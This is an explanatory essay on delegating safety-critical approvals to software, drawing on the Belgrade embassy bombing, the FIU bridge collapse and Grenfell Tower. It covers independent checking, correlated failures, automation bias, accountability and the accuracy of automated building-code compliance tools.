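# Delegating safety-critical approvals to AI in building control and military command

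## What an independent check is, and what changes when software does it

Building control is the public system through which a local authority decides whether someone may put up or alter a building. A military commander makes a similar decision when ruling on whether a force may strike a target. In both cases, the people who draw up the plan don't have final say over it. A second party checks it for mistakes before construction or the strike begins, because a mistake found later may already have killed people. Software, some of it AI, now does part of this checking, and in some arrangements no independent human repeats the software's checks.

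An independent check is a review by someone who did not make the plan, does not depend on whoever did, and works from separate information or methods. Approval is the act that allows building work or the use of military force to go ahead. It may be based on a check, but it has the same effect even if nobody checked the plan.

### One permit and one strike

An owner who wants to put up an apartment building in Los Angeles must file plans with the city's Department of Building and Safety (LADBS), which must approve them before it issues a permit, according to LADBS's *Building Permits*. In this review, called a plan check, reviewers compare the drawings and calculations with the building code. In the process described in LADBS's *What is involved in the building permit process?*, reviewers send back corrections, the applicant revises the plans, and the department verifies the revisions and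 issues the permit. Construction starts only then. Inspectors check the work as it progresses, before the builder covers it up, and a certificate of occupancy follows the final inspection.

State law makes one officer responsible for the check. Section 107 of the 2022 California Building Code, as adopted by the city of Cupertino, requires the building official, who is responsible for enforcing the code locally, to "examine or cause to be examined" the documents and determine whether the construction complies. The official may therefore have someone else read them. The plans are then stamped "Reviewed for Code Compliance".

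On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. In March, CIA officers had begun to consider a legitimate target, the headquarters of a Yugoslav military procurement agency. They had its street address, but a guided bomb needs coordinates. *Pickering on Embassy Bombing* (Pickering, 1999), the US government's explanation to Beijing, describes how an intelligence officer produced them. The officer marked three buildings with known addresses about a mile to the east, drew parallel lines from them to the agency's street, and wrongly assumed that house numbers ran the same way on parallel streets. This led the officer to the Chinese embassy, some 300 metres from the real headquarters.

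Three meetings at the CIA then considered the proposal, and nobody explained or questioned how the officer had found the building, according to the CIA's *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing* (1999). The file went forward with no warning about the location, and reviewers at the US military's European Command and on the Joint Staff assumed it was accurate. They compared the coordinates on the target sheet with a mapping analyst's database entry. They also looked for embassies and other protected sites nearby, but every database that listed the Chinese embassy had it at its old address, about four miles away. The file should also have gone to reviewers outside the Defense Department, but by mistake it did not. Senior officers approved the target, and a B-2 bomber dropped five 2,000-pound bombs on it, killing three Chinese journalists and injuring more than 20 people.

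The approving officers had asked serious questions about the target's military value and the likely harm to bystanders, but they had not asked whether this was the right building. In *Inadvertent Bombing of the Chinese Embassy in Belgrade, Yugoslavia, May 7, 1999*, his testimony to Congress as deputy secretary of defense, Hamre (1999) said that approvers do not normally question how a target was located, because they assume that someone has already done it properly. A building official who signs off structural calculations is in much the same position. Neither can redo the work, so neither approval is more reliable than the earlier check it depends on.

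### Advising, checking, approving and auditing

Advice is an opinion that the decision-maker may ignore. A check compares the plan with a standard and reports any differences. Approval allows the work to start or the weapon to be used. An audit takes place after the decision and assesses whether it was right.

Building departments often split the middle two between different people. Under National Inspection Corporation's *Plan Examination Process* (2018), a procedure for plan examiners, the examiner checks the drawings, lists apparent violations and reports them to the building official. The official then decides, without the examiner, whether to issue a formal order or speak informally with the applicant.

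American targeting doctrine makes similar distinctions. In the Defense Department's *JP 3-60* (2018), "vetting" means that intelligence agencies comment on targets the commander thinks risky. It is optional, and the comments do not limit the commander's authority to strike, so vetting is advice. "Validation" is a check, in which a board tests each target against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement. The joint force commander then approves a prioritized list. A separate no-strike list names protected places such as schools, hospitals and embassies. If the file on a target is wrong, the target could pass validation and still be the wrong building.

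An audit after a strike comes too late to protect the people it hit. On 29 August 2021, an American drone killed 10 civilians in Kabul, seven of them children. The Air Force's inspector general then interviewed 29 people, according to Axios' *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike* (2021). He attributed the strike to execution errors, communication breakdowns and confirmation bias, the habit of reading new evidence as support for what one already believes. CBS News reported that he recommended a "red team" to argue against the prevailing interpretation, which would have been a check if anyone had been doing it on the day of the strike.

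These acts are easy to confuse. An intelligence officer who had come across the Belgrade target by chance remembered that the procurement agency was a block away, and on 4 May he telephoned the task force in Naples to say so. He had found the error that three layers of review missed. But he had no place in the approval chain, so he could only advise, and by the time he reached Naples again on 7 May the aircraft was on its way.

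### How much to hand over

Software can take on more or less of this work. Four grades of delegation cover the main arrangements in both fields.

| Grade | What the software does | What a human does |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-check | Reviews the plan and reports to the applicant or a human reviewer; approves nothing | Carries out the full check and decides |
| Software check with human sign-off | Carries out the check | Reads the result and signs, perhaps without repeating any of it |
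| Automatic approval with later audit | Checks and approves | Examines some or all approvals afterwards |
| Approval with no human review | Checks and approves | Nothing, before or after |

In the first two grades a person formally decides. Military writers would call most such software a decision-support system, which gathers, ranks or recommends options and leaves the decision to an officer. The term is little guide to how much the officer checks. With a pre-check the human examines the plan, whereas with sign-off the human may examine only the software's report on it. An outsider watching someone click "approve" could not tell which had happened. The Belgrade reviewers were already close to sign-off in 1999, although their software was only a database.

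Automatic approval with a later audit makes some sense for buildings, because construction is slow enough that an auditor who finds a fault in the first week can stop the job before the frame goes up. Building codes already allow something similar. Under Section 107, an official may permit the foundations before the applicant has submitted drawings for the whole building, and the builder goes ahead at his own risk. A bombing leaves no such time to catch a mistake, so a later audit can improve future strikes but gives the people at the target no more protection than having no human review at all.

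### What makes a check independent

Engineers who build spacecraft and weapons use independent verification and validation, in which an outside team tests whether critical software matches its specification and does its job. The National Academies' *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software* divides the team's independence into technical, managerial and financial parts, as does NASA's current guidance, *SWE-141*. For building permits and military strikes, it helps to divide the technical part further, which gives four conditions: people, information, method and incentives.

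The easiest condition to meet is that the people who check the work are not the people who did it. City plan checkers did not design the building, and European Command's reviewers had not drawn the lines on the map.

The Belgrade reviews failed because they did not draw on separate information. The American databases of targets and of protected sites "were not independently constructed", in Pickering's words, so the embassy's old address was in all of them and each appeared to confirm the others. The new address would have been easy to find, since it was in the Belgrade phone book and American diplomats had visited the building. Plan checkers have a milder form of the same problem. They work largely from what the applicant submits, including the soil report, and if that report is wrong, the designer and the reviewer can make the same mistake. Site inspections matter partly because an inspector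 sees something that did not come from the applicant's file.

Using a separate method means reaching the answer another way, such as recalculating a beam from scratch instead of following the designer's arithmetic line by line. The National Academies want the outside team to have its own tools and, where it must share tools, to test them to make sure they do not hide errors. Software makes it easy to lose this separation. If a designer revises the drawings until a code-checking program reports no violations, and the city then runs the same version of that program on the same file, the city will get the same result and miss the same errors. Its run is therefore not an independent check.

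An independent checker must be able to report bad news without losing money or work. NASA bars any company associated with the developer from doing the review and forbids even a perceived conflict of interest. Software has no income to lose, but the firm that sells it does, and that firm's customers may include the people whose plans the software checks.

Some checking teams are more independent of the developers than others. The US Navy's Trident submarine program used a strict form of independence, with one naval laboratory writing software and another testing it. The National Academies described a looser form, the "embedded" team, which works beside the developers under the same managers and can drift into approving the group's mistakes. Yet the Air Force told the same committee that the more separate a checking team was from the developers, the later its findings arrived. Late findings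 are usually tolerable for a building department, but often not for a military headquarters in the middle of a campaign.

### How checks fail together

A single point of failure is one component or person whose error alone is enough to cause the accident. A second check is meant to remove it, so that two things have to go wrong. A common-cause failure, such as the one the address caused in Belgrade, restores the single point of failure. Electropedia's *common cause failures* (2015), part of an international technical vocabulary, defines these as failures of several items, otherwise thought independent, that result from a single cause. They have long been a concern in nuclear engineering, and the NRC, the American nuclear regulator, counts them among the significant reasons why safety systems are unavailable when needed. University of Idaho's *Common cause failures* lists vibration, miscalibration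 and poor maintenance as typical causes, and warns that a reliability model that ignores common-cause failures may dangerously underestimate the risk.

The result was a false pass, a check that reports compliance or validity despite a fault. A false pass does more harm than a missing check because later reviewers rely on it. CIA director George Tenet said the wrong location "took on the mantle of fact" once the first meetings had let it through.

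Software changes the pattern of false passes. Human reviewers miss different things on different days, but if a program's minimum stair width is set too low, it will wrongly pass narrow stairs in every city that uses that version until somebody notices. Correcting the number fixes every later check, whereas a human reviewer may repeat a mistake after being corrected. Models that learn from data are less uniform than fixed rules, but copies of one model share the same training and therefore many of the same weaknesses.

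Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, and it isn't always due to laziness. Pickering explained that nobody questioned the embassy's coordinates partly because the procedures had produced so many correct locations before, and Hamre put their success rate at 99.9 percent. Trusting such a record is reasonable in any given case. But a human check is valuable because it can catch the system's rare errors, and a long run of correct answers gives the reviewer good reason to stop looking for them.

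### The arithmetic of two checks

How much a second check adds depends on how often it misses faults and on whether it misses the same ones. Let m1 and m2 be the chances that the first and second check miss a given fault, and let r be the correlation between their misses. Then:

P(both miss) = m1·m2 + r·√( m1(1 − m1) · m2(1 − m2) )

This follows from the definition of correlation. Each check is scored 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch, so the average of the product of the two scores is the chance that both miss. Subtracting m1·m2 leaves the covariance, which equals r times the product of the two standard deviations. A score that is 1 with probability m has a standard deviation of √(m(1 − m)).

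Suppose 100 faulty plans go through two checks that each miss 20% of faulty plans. The first term is then 0.04 and the square root is 0.16. If the misses are uncorrelated (r = 0), 4 faulty plans pass both checks. At r = 0.5, 12 pass, and at r = 1, 20 pass, as many as would pass a single check. At r = 0.5, the second check misses 60% of the faulty plans that got past the first, though it still misses only 20% of all faulty plans.

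So a second checker that misses fewer faults can still let more faulty plans through the two checks combined. Suppose the first check still misses 20% of faults, and there are two candidates for the second. One misses only 10% but shares many blind spots with the first (r = 0.5), so 8 of every 100 faulty plans pass both checks. The other misses 30%, but its misses are uncorrelated with the first checker's (r = 0), so only 6 get through. Correlation can even be negative, when each checker tends to catch the faults the other misses. In the earlier example, where both checks miss 20%, they would together catch every fault if r were −0.25. The maximum correlation also depends on the miss rates, and r can reach 1 only if they are equal.

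Automation bias affects r. A reviewer who accepts whatever the software passes will miss everything the software misses, however good that reviewer would have been alone. Nuclear risk analysts make a similar adjustment when one human action follows another. *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) describes a standard method that sorts the dependence between successive actions into five levels, beginning at zero. For any particular pair of checkers, r can be measured by giving both the same set of faults.

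A single value of r can also mislead, because it averages over different kinds of fault. Hamre observed that a refinery or a railway yard is easy to recognise from the air, but an office building in a city is not. Two checks may therefore be close to independent on most targets, yet fail together almost every time on a building whose occupant has moved. To Hamre's knowledge, the embassy in Belgrade was the only target misidentified in this way among more than 900, but that low overall rate does not show how likely the error is for buildings of that kind.

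The formula also leaves out severity, so it counts a mislabelled door and an undersized column as one fault each. It ignores the time and money lost when a checker wrongly rejects a sound plan. It also doesn't cover what happens after someone detects an error, as the officer who telephoned Naples did.

Perhaps the most awkward omission is that designers may take less care because a check follows. With one check, 20 of the 100 faulty plans pass. Adding a second at r = 0.5 cuts that to 12, but if designers relax and submit 167 faulty plans instead of 100, about 20 pass again. Checks can also make designers more careful. The Air Force told the National Academies committee that just having a capable checking team gave developers a strong incentive to do good work. Which effect is stronger probably depends on the consequences of a failed check for the designer, and these are very small for a pre-check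 that anyone can rerun for free.

### Answering, paying and taking the blame

When an approval turns out wrong, somebody may have to explain it, somebody may have to pay, and somebody may deserve blame. These can be different people, as they were after Belgrade.

Being answerable means owing an explanation and a remedy. Tenet and Hamre both volunteered to be answerable. Tenet told Congress that he was ultimately responsible for the intelligence failure. Hamre replied that the Defense Department drops the bombs, so the error was the department's, and that he and his colleagues were "absolutely responsible" for procedures that let honest mistakes through.

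The United States was careful about liability, meaning a legal duty to pay, when it gave $4.5 million to the injured and the families of the dead. Dumbaugh (2000), in *Chinese Embassy Bombing in Belgrade*, records the money as a "voluntary humanitarian payment". Officials worried that people might see such payments as outright compensation and bring similar claims, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. to Pay $4.5 Million for Bombing of Chinese Embassy in Yugoslavia*.

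A person is blameworthy if they have done wrong in a way that merits censure. Hamre found no intentional wrongdoing. The Los Angeles Times (2000) reported that the CIA nevertheless fired one employee and gave six others punishments ranging from oral warnings to letters of reprimand. In his first message to staff, released by the CIA (1999), Tenet had been vaguer, writing "We all share the blame".

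When many people share the blame for a failure, sometimes none of them can be held responsible. The inspector general who examined the Kabul strike found no violation of law and no individual conduct amounting to criminal negligence. He found "an aggregate process breakdown, in which many people are involved", as quoted in Roll Call's *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike* (2021).

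An accountability gap exists when an approval leads to harm and nobody can fairly, or in practice, be held to account. This can happen when many people each contribute a small, forgivable error, or when software gave the approval, since a program cannot pay damages or deserve a reprimand.

Philosophers and lawyers disagree about how often such gaps are real and who should fill them. For permits, the wording of the building code gives a partial answer. An official who has a program read the plans has still "caused" them "to be examined", and on a plain reading the official keeps the duty to find out whether the building complies, and so must answer for the result. It is much less clear whether it would be fair to blame the official for a wrong number in a vendor's rules, particularly if the official had no way to see it.

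## The Florida International University bridge and Grenfell Tower: failures under human checking

A large structure usually passes through four layers of checking, so the building official is not the only person looking for a designer's mistakes. The designer's own firm checks its calculations before issuing them. On difficult structures, an independent checking engineer then redoes the calculations. Next, the building authority checks the plans, and inspectors check the work on site. Site inspections can catch mistakes that a check of the design cannot, such as a builder leaving out half the steel in a column.

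Some countries regulate who may act as the checking engineer. In Germany, a *Prüfingenieur* is a structural engineer recognised by a state government as fit to check other engineers' calculations, after about ten years of practice and an assessment by a board. In the classic form of the system, the building authority assigns the job and the state sets the fee according to the value and difficulty of the structure, so nobody can bargain it down. A *Prüfingenieur* who was involved in the design in any way must decline the job.

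Britain's standard for highway bridges instead grades checks by sorting structures into four categories, numbered 0 to 3. For the simplest structures, another engineer in the design team may do the check. Category 2 needs a separate team, which can belong to the same firm. Category 3, which includes unconventional designs and spans of more than 50 metres, needs a different firm. In categories 2 and 3, the checkers do their own analysis without seeing the designer's calculations. Britain developed this system in response to a series of box-girder bridge collapses around 1970.

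Florida's rule for unusual bridges is nearly as strict on paper. The state's Department of Transportation (FDOT) requires an independent peer review if a bridge's type, materials or construction method is new, and the reviewing firm may have no other part in the project. The firm must employ at least three licensed engineers, each with five years' experience of designing complex concrete bridges. FDOT's manual, quoted in the NTSB's *Pedestrian Bridge Collapse Over SW 8th Street* (2019), requires verification "using different programs and independent processes", not just a check of the designer's arithmetic. But the state did not choose the reviewer or set the fee, and for the Florida International University bridge in 2016, the designer did both.

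### The bridge over SW 8th Street

Florida International University wanted a footbridge across SW 8th Street, an eight-lane road beside its campus near Miami. Its contractor, MCM, hired FIGG Bridge Engineers, which designed a concrete truss, a frame of struts joining the deck to a canopy. Truss bridges normally have two such frames side by side, usually made of steel. This one had a single line of concrete struts down the middle, so one failed joint could bring down the whole span. The NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, could find no other design like it.

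On 15 March 2018, before the bridge was finished, its 174-foot main span fell onto cars waiting at a red light. One worker and five people in the vehicles died, and ten others were injured.

The joint that failed was at the north end, where a sloping strut called member 11 met the deck beside an upright called member 12. Under load, a sloping strut pushes sideways as well as down. Friction and the steel bars crossing the joint have to keep the sideways push from sliding the strut off the end of the deck. FIGG miscalculated both the sideways push and the joint's resistance to it.

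FIGG had four computer models of the bridge. One, of the finished structure, gave a sideways force of about 2,000 kips at this joint (a kip is 1,000 pounds of force). FIGG based the design on two other models, which gave less than 1,000. After the collapse, four staff members at the Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) each modelled the bridge as it had stood that day, using a different software package. Their results ranged from 1,806 to 1,846 kips. FIGG's design figure was about 850 kips, or 46 percent, too low. FIGG did not tell investigators why it hadn't used its higher result.

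For the resistance, FIGG used a formula from the American bridge code:

V = φ · [ c·A + μ·( Aₛ·f + P ) ]

The term c·A is the bond between the two pours of concrete, which FIGG took as zero. The friction factor μ was 1.0, Aₛ·f is the strength of the steel bars crossing the joint, and P is the permanent force pressing the strut onto the deck. The total is multiplied by φ, a safety reduction of 0.9. Designers are supposed to assume that a load will be heavier than expected where it does harm and lighter where it helps. P helps because pressing the surfaces together increases friction, but FIGG multiplied the bridge's own weight by 1.25 when calculating P. The FHWA recommends 0.90 and considers 1.0 the highest justifiable value. FIGG also included the weight of pedestrians, who would not always be there. Its estimate of the resistance was about 20 percent higher than the FHWA's.

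These errors compound. If the calculated load is 54 percent of the actual load and the calculated strength is 120 percent of the actual strength, the joint's calculated ratio of strength to load is about 2.2 times the actual ratio.

### What the peer reviewer left out

The peer review was supposed to have a competent engineer calculate the force at that joint from scratch, and that engineer would very probably have noticed a discrepancy of this size.

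FIGG had planned to give the review to another of its own offices. In June 2016 FDOT told FIGG that it needed a separate firm, which FIGG had not included in its price. Louis Berger, an engineering company, bid $110,000 for what it called a "very thorough scope". Two rivals bid $85,000 and $63,000. On 11 August FIGG wrote to Louis Berger that the scope was unchanged and the fee was now $61,000. Louis Berger agreed the same day. It also cut its schedule from ten weeks to seven.

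Louis Berger built its own model in a different program, as the manual required. But the firm modelled the finished bridge as one structure and looked at the forces inside the struts. It did not check the joints or the stages of construction, when the span rested on different supports and carried different forces. The engineer who did the work told investigators that he had suggested analysing the joints, but that the budget and time for it "was not agreed upon with the designer". The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had amended the contract to match this smaller job. Louis Berger signed and sealed letters certifying that the plans complied with state and federal requirements.

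The reviewer thus met two of the conditions for independence, separate people and a separate method. Its incentives were poor, since the firm whose work it was judging had chosen it and negotiated down its price. (Florida also lets building owners hire their own plan checkers, under a law discussed later.) But even a reviewer with ideal incentives would have missed faults in the joints, because they were outside the review's scope. A second check that does not examine joints has a miss rate of 100 percent for faults in them, so it adds nothing to the first check's ability to catch those faults.

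FDOT's manual called for a comprehensive review and required the work to meet state and national standards that cover construction stages, but it did not explicitly require the reviewer to check every joint. The NTSB concluded that the collapse might not have happened if the manual had done so.

Louis Berger was also unqualified. FDOT had rejected its application for this class of work in 2013 because the engineers it put forward had not shown the necessary experience. An error in processing paper records then put the firm on the qualified list on FDOT's website. When FIGG asked, Louis Berger pointed to the website, even though the firm had received FDOT's refusal. FIGG did not ask for the official letter of qualification, and FDOT accepted the signed certificates without checking its own files. The Belgrade reviewers failed to catch the embassy's outdated address in much the same way.

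### Nineteen days of cracks

Site inspection, the last layer, did find the fault. On 24 February 2018, workers removing the temporary supports under the newly cast span heard a loud crack and found cracking at the joint. On 10 March the contractor moved the span into place over the road and released the tension in two steel rods inside member 11, because only the move had required it. The cracks grew quickly, and before the collapse they were more than 40 times as wide as the 0.016 inches engineers often accept in reinforced concrete.

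Bolton, Perez and Associates, the firm inspecting the work for the university, sent MCM three reports on cracks and asked for the designer's analysis. Its inspectors were the first checkers to have information that did not come from FIGG's drawings. But the job of interpreting the cracks went back to FIGG, whose own calculations had caused them. FIGG answered on 13 March that the cracks were not a safety issue and recommended retightening the rods in member 11, on the theory that this would return the bridge to its condition when the cracks were smaller.

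A change to the design would have needed a fresh peer review. FIGG regarded retightening the rods as going back a step, not as a change, so nobody reviewed it. Because the rods ran along the sloping strut, tightening them pushed the joint sideways with about 1.6 times the downward force.

On 14 March, the subcontractor that was to tighten the rods wrote to MCM that the designer needed to analyse the bridge before anyone did more work on it. MCM replied that FIGG had already evaluated the cracks. The subcontractor, like the officer who telephoned Naples about the Belgrade target, could raise a doubt but had no power to stop the work.

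At nine the next morning FIGG presented its view to the university, MCM, FDOT and Bolton, Perez. According to Bolton, Perez's minutes, FIGG's engineer, who had been on the span an hour before, remarked that the cracks looked more significant in person than in photographs. FIGG's minutes omit the remark and record that no one expressed concern about the span's safety. The specialist inspector for the tightening was absent because Bolton, Perez had only just heard that the work was going ahead. The span collapsed at 1:46 p.m., immediately after the crew retightened the rods, with the road beneath still open. Bolton, Perez could have worked with FDOT and the university to close the road, but none of them tried to.

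The NTSB named FIGG's calculation errors as the probable cause and the inadequate peer review as a contributing one. It does not assign legal blame. It recommended that peer reviewers of such bridges check the forces at every joint, and that they produce their qualification letter before FDOT lets them certify anything. Commenting on those recommendations in *Florida International University Pedestrian Bridge Collapse*, a committee of the American Society of Civil Engineers stressed the need to define roles and responsibilities in projects this complex. That seems right about the final morning, when five organisations were in the room and each could point to another with a better claim to decide.

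### Grenfell Tower

Using a public checker removes the haggling over fees, but it did not protect the residents of Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in west London where a fire on 14 June 2017 killed 72 people. The flames climbed a new outer wall that contractors had added during a refurbishment. Its panels were thin sheets of aluminium around a core of polyethylene, a plastic that burns readily, with combustible insulation behind them. According to the Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *Phase 2 Report* (2024), the requirement for building control approval should have ensured that someone found and corrected such errors before work began.

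The Royal Borough of Kensington and Chelsea owned the tower, and its building control department had to approve the work. English law required the applicant to deposit full plans showing that the work would comply with the building regulations. The council then had five weeks to decide, or up to two months if both parties agreed. It had to pass the plans unless they were defective or showed a breach, so a surveyor who found nothing wrong was supposed to approve them even if he had not checked them carefully.

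The law required the external walls to "adequately resist the spread of fire". Government guidance described two ways to meet this requirement. A designer could follow rules for the separate parts of the wall, including a restriction on combustible insulation in buildings with a storey 18 metres or more above the ground, or rely on a full-scale fire test of the whole wall. The insulation boards on Grenfell did not comply with the guidance on combustible materials. Most of the witnesses who gave the Grenfell Tower Inquiry evidence about the design thought the team had followed the rules for separate parts, or did not know which method it had chosen. Any of them could have exposed the problem by asking which method the team was using.

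John Hoban, the council's surveyor, was short of time. Inside Housing's *Austerity measures left council inspector who approved Grenfell reviewing 130 projects* reports his evidence that the department had lost many of its staff and the rest had taken on their work. He resigned ten weeks before the fire, saying that he could not do the job as he had been taught to. Hoban had reason to emphasise his workload because his own conduct was in question, but his account has some support from an internal email at Rydon, the main contractor, which described the department as "swamped".

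He also relied on product certificates. *Grenfell building control inspector fell below the standards of a competent surveyor*, published by Inside Housing, reports his admission that he may have "just looked at the first page" of the one for the cladding panels. He approved the insulation without reading its full specification. More careful reading would have helped, though perhaps less than one would hope, because the panel certificate misled every designer and surveyor in the country who trusted it. The manufacturer, Arconic, knew from tests that the panels burned far worse when folded into hanging trays, as they were at Grenfell, than when riveted flat, and had not given that result to the body that issued the certificate.

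Other documents gave the impression that specialists had dealt with the wall. In a fire strategy, the consultancy Exova stated that the refurbishment would have "no adverse impact" on external fire spread and that a later issue would confirm this. Exova never completed the strategy. The council also had to consult the fire authority, but both sides expected the authority to comment only on escape routes and access for firefighters, except on the riskiest projects. Someone reading the file could have assumed that the fire consultant, the product certificate or the consultation with the fire authority covered the outside of the building.

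The council later told the Inquiry that it apologised unreservedly. Inside Housing's *RBKC building control officers failed to request basic details of Grenfell cladding* lists the failings the council admitted, which include not noticing that the plans lacked enough cavity barriers, the seals that stop fire from travelling through the gap behind cladding. The council had still issued a completion certificate on 7 July 2016, eleven months before the fire. In law, the certificate was evidence, though not conclusive evidence, that the building met the regulations.

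### England's gateways

Parliament responded with the Building Safety Act 2022. Most of its building-control provisions took effect in October 2023. Its strictest rules apply to "higher-risk" buildings, mainly residential blocks at least 18 metres or seven storeys high.

The new rules specify who holds the duties that were left unclear between the parties at Grenfell. The client, a principal designer and a principal contractor each have a legal duty to plan and manage their part of the work so that it complies with the regulations, and each must be competent to do it. An official's approval does not relieve them of those duties.

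Three approval points, called gateways, replace the old five-week decision on tall blocks. The first comes at the planning stage. At the second, the builder may not start construction until the regulator has approved the design. The third comes at the end, and residents may not move in without a completion certificate. Applicants now have to show how the building will comply before any work begins.

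The law also ended developers' choice of checker for higher-risk buildings. Developers could previously go to the council or hire a private "approved inspector", and the two competed for business. The Building Safety Regulator is now the only building control authority for these buildings. In 2025 ministers appointed a panel to consider whether anybody with a commercial interest should carry out building control on any building.

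The new checks have caused long delays. The regulator was supposed to decide on a new tower within 12 weeks, but in 2025 many decisions took more than six months. Developers complained that they had too little guidance and heard nothing while they waited. The regulator replied that many applications failed to show compliance at all. That was presumably also true before 2023, when fewer people were checking. Some of the delayed projects were meant to strip dangerous cladding from occupied blocks, which also requires approval, so slow checks left residents at risk for longer.

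The government kept the gateways but reorganised the regulator. In June 2025 it announced new leadership and a fast-track process with more specialists working inside the regulator. Until then, the regulator had put together a team from councils, fire services and private firms for each application. In January 2026 the regulator left the Health and Safety Executive, the workplace-safety agency that had housed it, and became a separate body. The UK government's *Grenfell Tower Inquiry Phase 2 Report Government Response One Year On* tracks progress on the Inquiry's recommendations, including those for the construction industry. It is too early to say whether the gateways catch more faults. The rejections show that the regulator is reading applications, but their number doesn't measure how many it approves by mistake.

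### How many errors could checking have caught?

Two disasters cannot show how often checks fail, because the faults that checkers catch do not go on to cause disasters. The usual starting point for a wider view is Matousek and Schneider's 1976 ETH Zurich study of some 800 structural failures, which is cited in later work such as *Checking Models in Structural Design*. In the figures generally quoted from the study, the next person in the process would have found about a third of the errors by reading the documents carefully, and additional checks could have caught rather more than half, leaving perhaps one in eight that checking would have missed.

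Those figures are encouraging about what checking could achieve, but they don't measure how well checkers perform. The people who classified each failure already knew what had gone wrong, which makes a fault much easier to see. The sample also includes only failures, so it leaves out the errors that checkers caught in time. The Florida bridge and Grenfell would both count as preventable by checking, even though both had checkers.

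Measuring a miss rate requires knowing how many faults there were to find. *Human error in structural reliability IV efficiency in design checking* describes an experiment in which researchers planted several errors in wind-load calculations for a low-rise frame and had practising structural engineers check them. They compared the engineers' success with the size of each error, its effect on the design and the time spent looking, and concluded that the existing mathematical models of checking were too simple. A single exercise on a simple frame is limited evidence about the checking of an unusual bridge, but it is the right kind of test, and anyone could test a program on the same calculations.

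The Florida case suggests that such models can easily leave out the limits on what a reviewer is paid to check. FIGG's error was enormous and at the most dangerous place on the bridge, so its size and consequences alone should have made it among the easiest to find. The reviewer missed it because nobody had paid for a check there. An exercise that gives every participant the full calculations cannot detect this kind of failure, which arises when two companies agree on a fee.

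This affects how far either side can use these cases to argue about software. Those who want to keep a human reviewer usually picture one with a full scope, enough time and an employer willing to accept bad news, and many reviewers have none of these. Those who want to replace the reviewer cannot treat Grenfell as a measure of human ability, because it shows what happens when an overworked surveyor reads only the first page of a certificate. A program can easily read every page, but its makers can leave joints out of its rules as easily as FIGG and Louis Berger left them out of a seven-week review, and a vendor competing on price has some reason to do so.

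A military staff can cut the scope and time of its reviews in the same way. The review at Belgrade was too narrow because the approving officers never asked whether they had the right building. If a headquarters doubles its daily list of targets but keeps the same number of reviewers, it halves the time available for each target, just as a contract could.

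## How software checks a plan against a building code, and how accurate it is

A plan-checking program can find a fault only if somebody has turned the relevant clause of the building code into a test and the relevant part of the design into data. Researchers call this process automated compliance checking. *Reinforcement learning to improve large language model-based automated code compliance systems* (Shi, Dang and colleagues, 2026) lists its four usual stages as interpreting the rules, preparing the building model, running the rules and reporting the results.

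### From clause to verdict

The International Residential Code, a model code for American houses, requires stairways to have a clear width of at least 36 inches. For software to check this, a programmer has to specify which objects the clause covers, which property to measure, the limit and any exceptions. The programmer also has to define "clear", for instance by deciding whether a handrail reduces the width.

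The program then needs the stair's width. A building information model (BIM), a 3D model with data attached to each element, may record the width, but a drawing shows the stair only as a row of parallel lines. *Towards an automated AI-based framework for floor plan compliance checks* (2026) lists the steps that must come before a drawing can be checked: finding the scale, detecting objects such as doors, and separating walls from rooms. A mistake in any of these steps can make the verdict wrong.

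Next, the program matches the words of the code to the labels in the design. The code has rules for "habitable rooms", but the designer may have called a room "Bed 2", or given it no label. In *Large Language Model-Driven Code Compliance Checking in Building Information Modeling*, Madireddy, Kim and colleagues (2025) had language models write checking scripts for Revit, a widely used BIM program. For most rules, the researchers had to tell the language model where in Revit to look, because designers define the same objects in different ways.

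The software's report should allow verdicts of pass, fail and unknown, with "unknown" covering missing data and conflicting readings. Madireddy and colleagues asked for only two lists, one of compliant elements and one of non-compliant elements. A room the script never found would be on neither list, and a reader who saw nothing under "non-compliant" could easily take that for a pass.

### One flat, two mistakes

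Singapore's fire code, as Shi and colleagues quote it, says that nobody in a flat may be more than 20 metres' travel from its entrance door. A program can test this by laying a grid of points over the floor, finding the shortest walking route from each point to the door, and comparing the longest of those routes with the limit:

longest route = max over all points p of (shortest walking distance from p to an entrance door)

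pass if longest route ≤ limit

Suppose the longest route in one flat has three legs, which the plan labels as 6.0, 8.5 and 7.0 metres. The total is 21.5 metres, which is over the 20-metre limit, so the flat fails. Suppose also that a later clause, invented for this example, cuts the limit to 15 metres where the only way out passes through an open kitchen, as it does here. The software misreads 8.5 as 3.5 and misses the later clause. It calculates a route of 16.5 metres, compares that with the 20-metre limit and reports a pass.

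| | Later clause applied (limit 15 m) | Later clause overlooked (limit 20 m) |
|---|---|---|
| Label read correctly (route 21.5 m) | Fail | Fail |
| 8.5 misread as 3.5 (route 16.5 m) | Fail | Pass |

The correct verdict is "fail" in every cell. Neither mistake alone changes the software's verdict, so someone who tested the rule and the drawing reader separately on this flat would see correct verdicts and might not notice either mistake. In a flat whose longest route is 18 metres, overlooking the later clause would be enough to cause a false pass.

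A misreading can cause a false pass if it makes a length too short where the code sets a maximum, or a width too large where the code sets a minimum, as for stairs. If the program had used the misread label to set the scale for the whole sheet, every length would have shrunk to about 41 percent of its true value. Escape routes that are too long would then pass, while doors and stairs that are wide enough would fail, though those failures would at least make someone suspicious. A more careful program would compare the printed dimension with the length of the line beside it and return "unknown" when they disagreed.

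Some exceptions relax a rule instead of tightening it. If the software overlooks one of these, it raises a false alarm, which wastes the applicant's time but doesn't let a dangerous design through.

### Rules from programmers and rules from language models

In the older approach, programmers write every rule by hand. COMcheck, the US Department of Energy's program for checking designs against energy codes, works this way. *Automatic Building Code Review* (Wan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared it with language models by asking how much lighting power the 2022 edition of a standard American energy code allows in a 500-square-metre bank. Several models were asked directly, and models were also allowed to search the text of the code. The answers included 5,500, 7,585, 5,400 and 3,019 watts. When a language model instead passed the question to COMcheck, the answer was always the correct one,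 3,019 watts.

The wrong answers came largely from using the wrong table. All of them were too high, so a bank with 5,000 watts of lighting would have wrongly passed under three of the four figures. A single question can't establish an error rate, and this one tested only knowledge of the code, since it supplied the floor area and didn't require the model to read a drawing. But it shows that a language model can give a false pass without misreading the plans.

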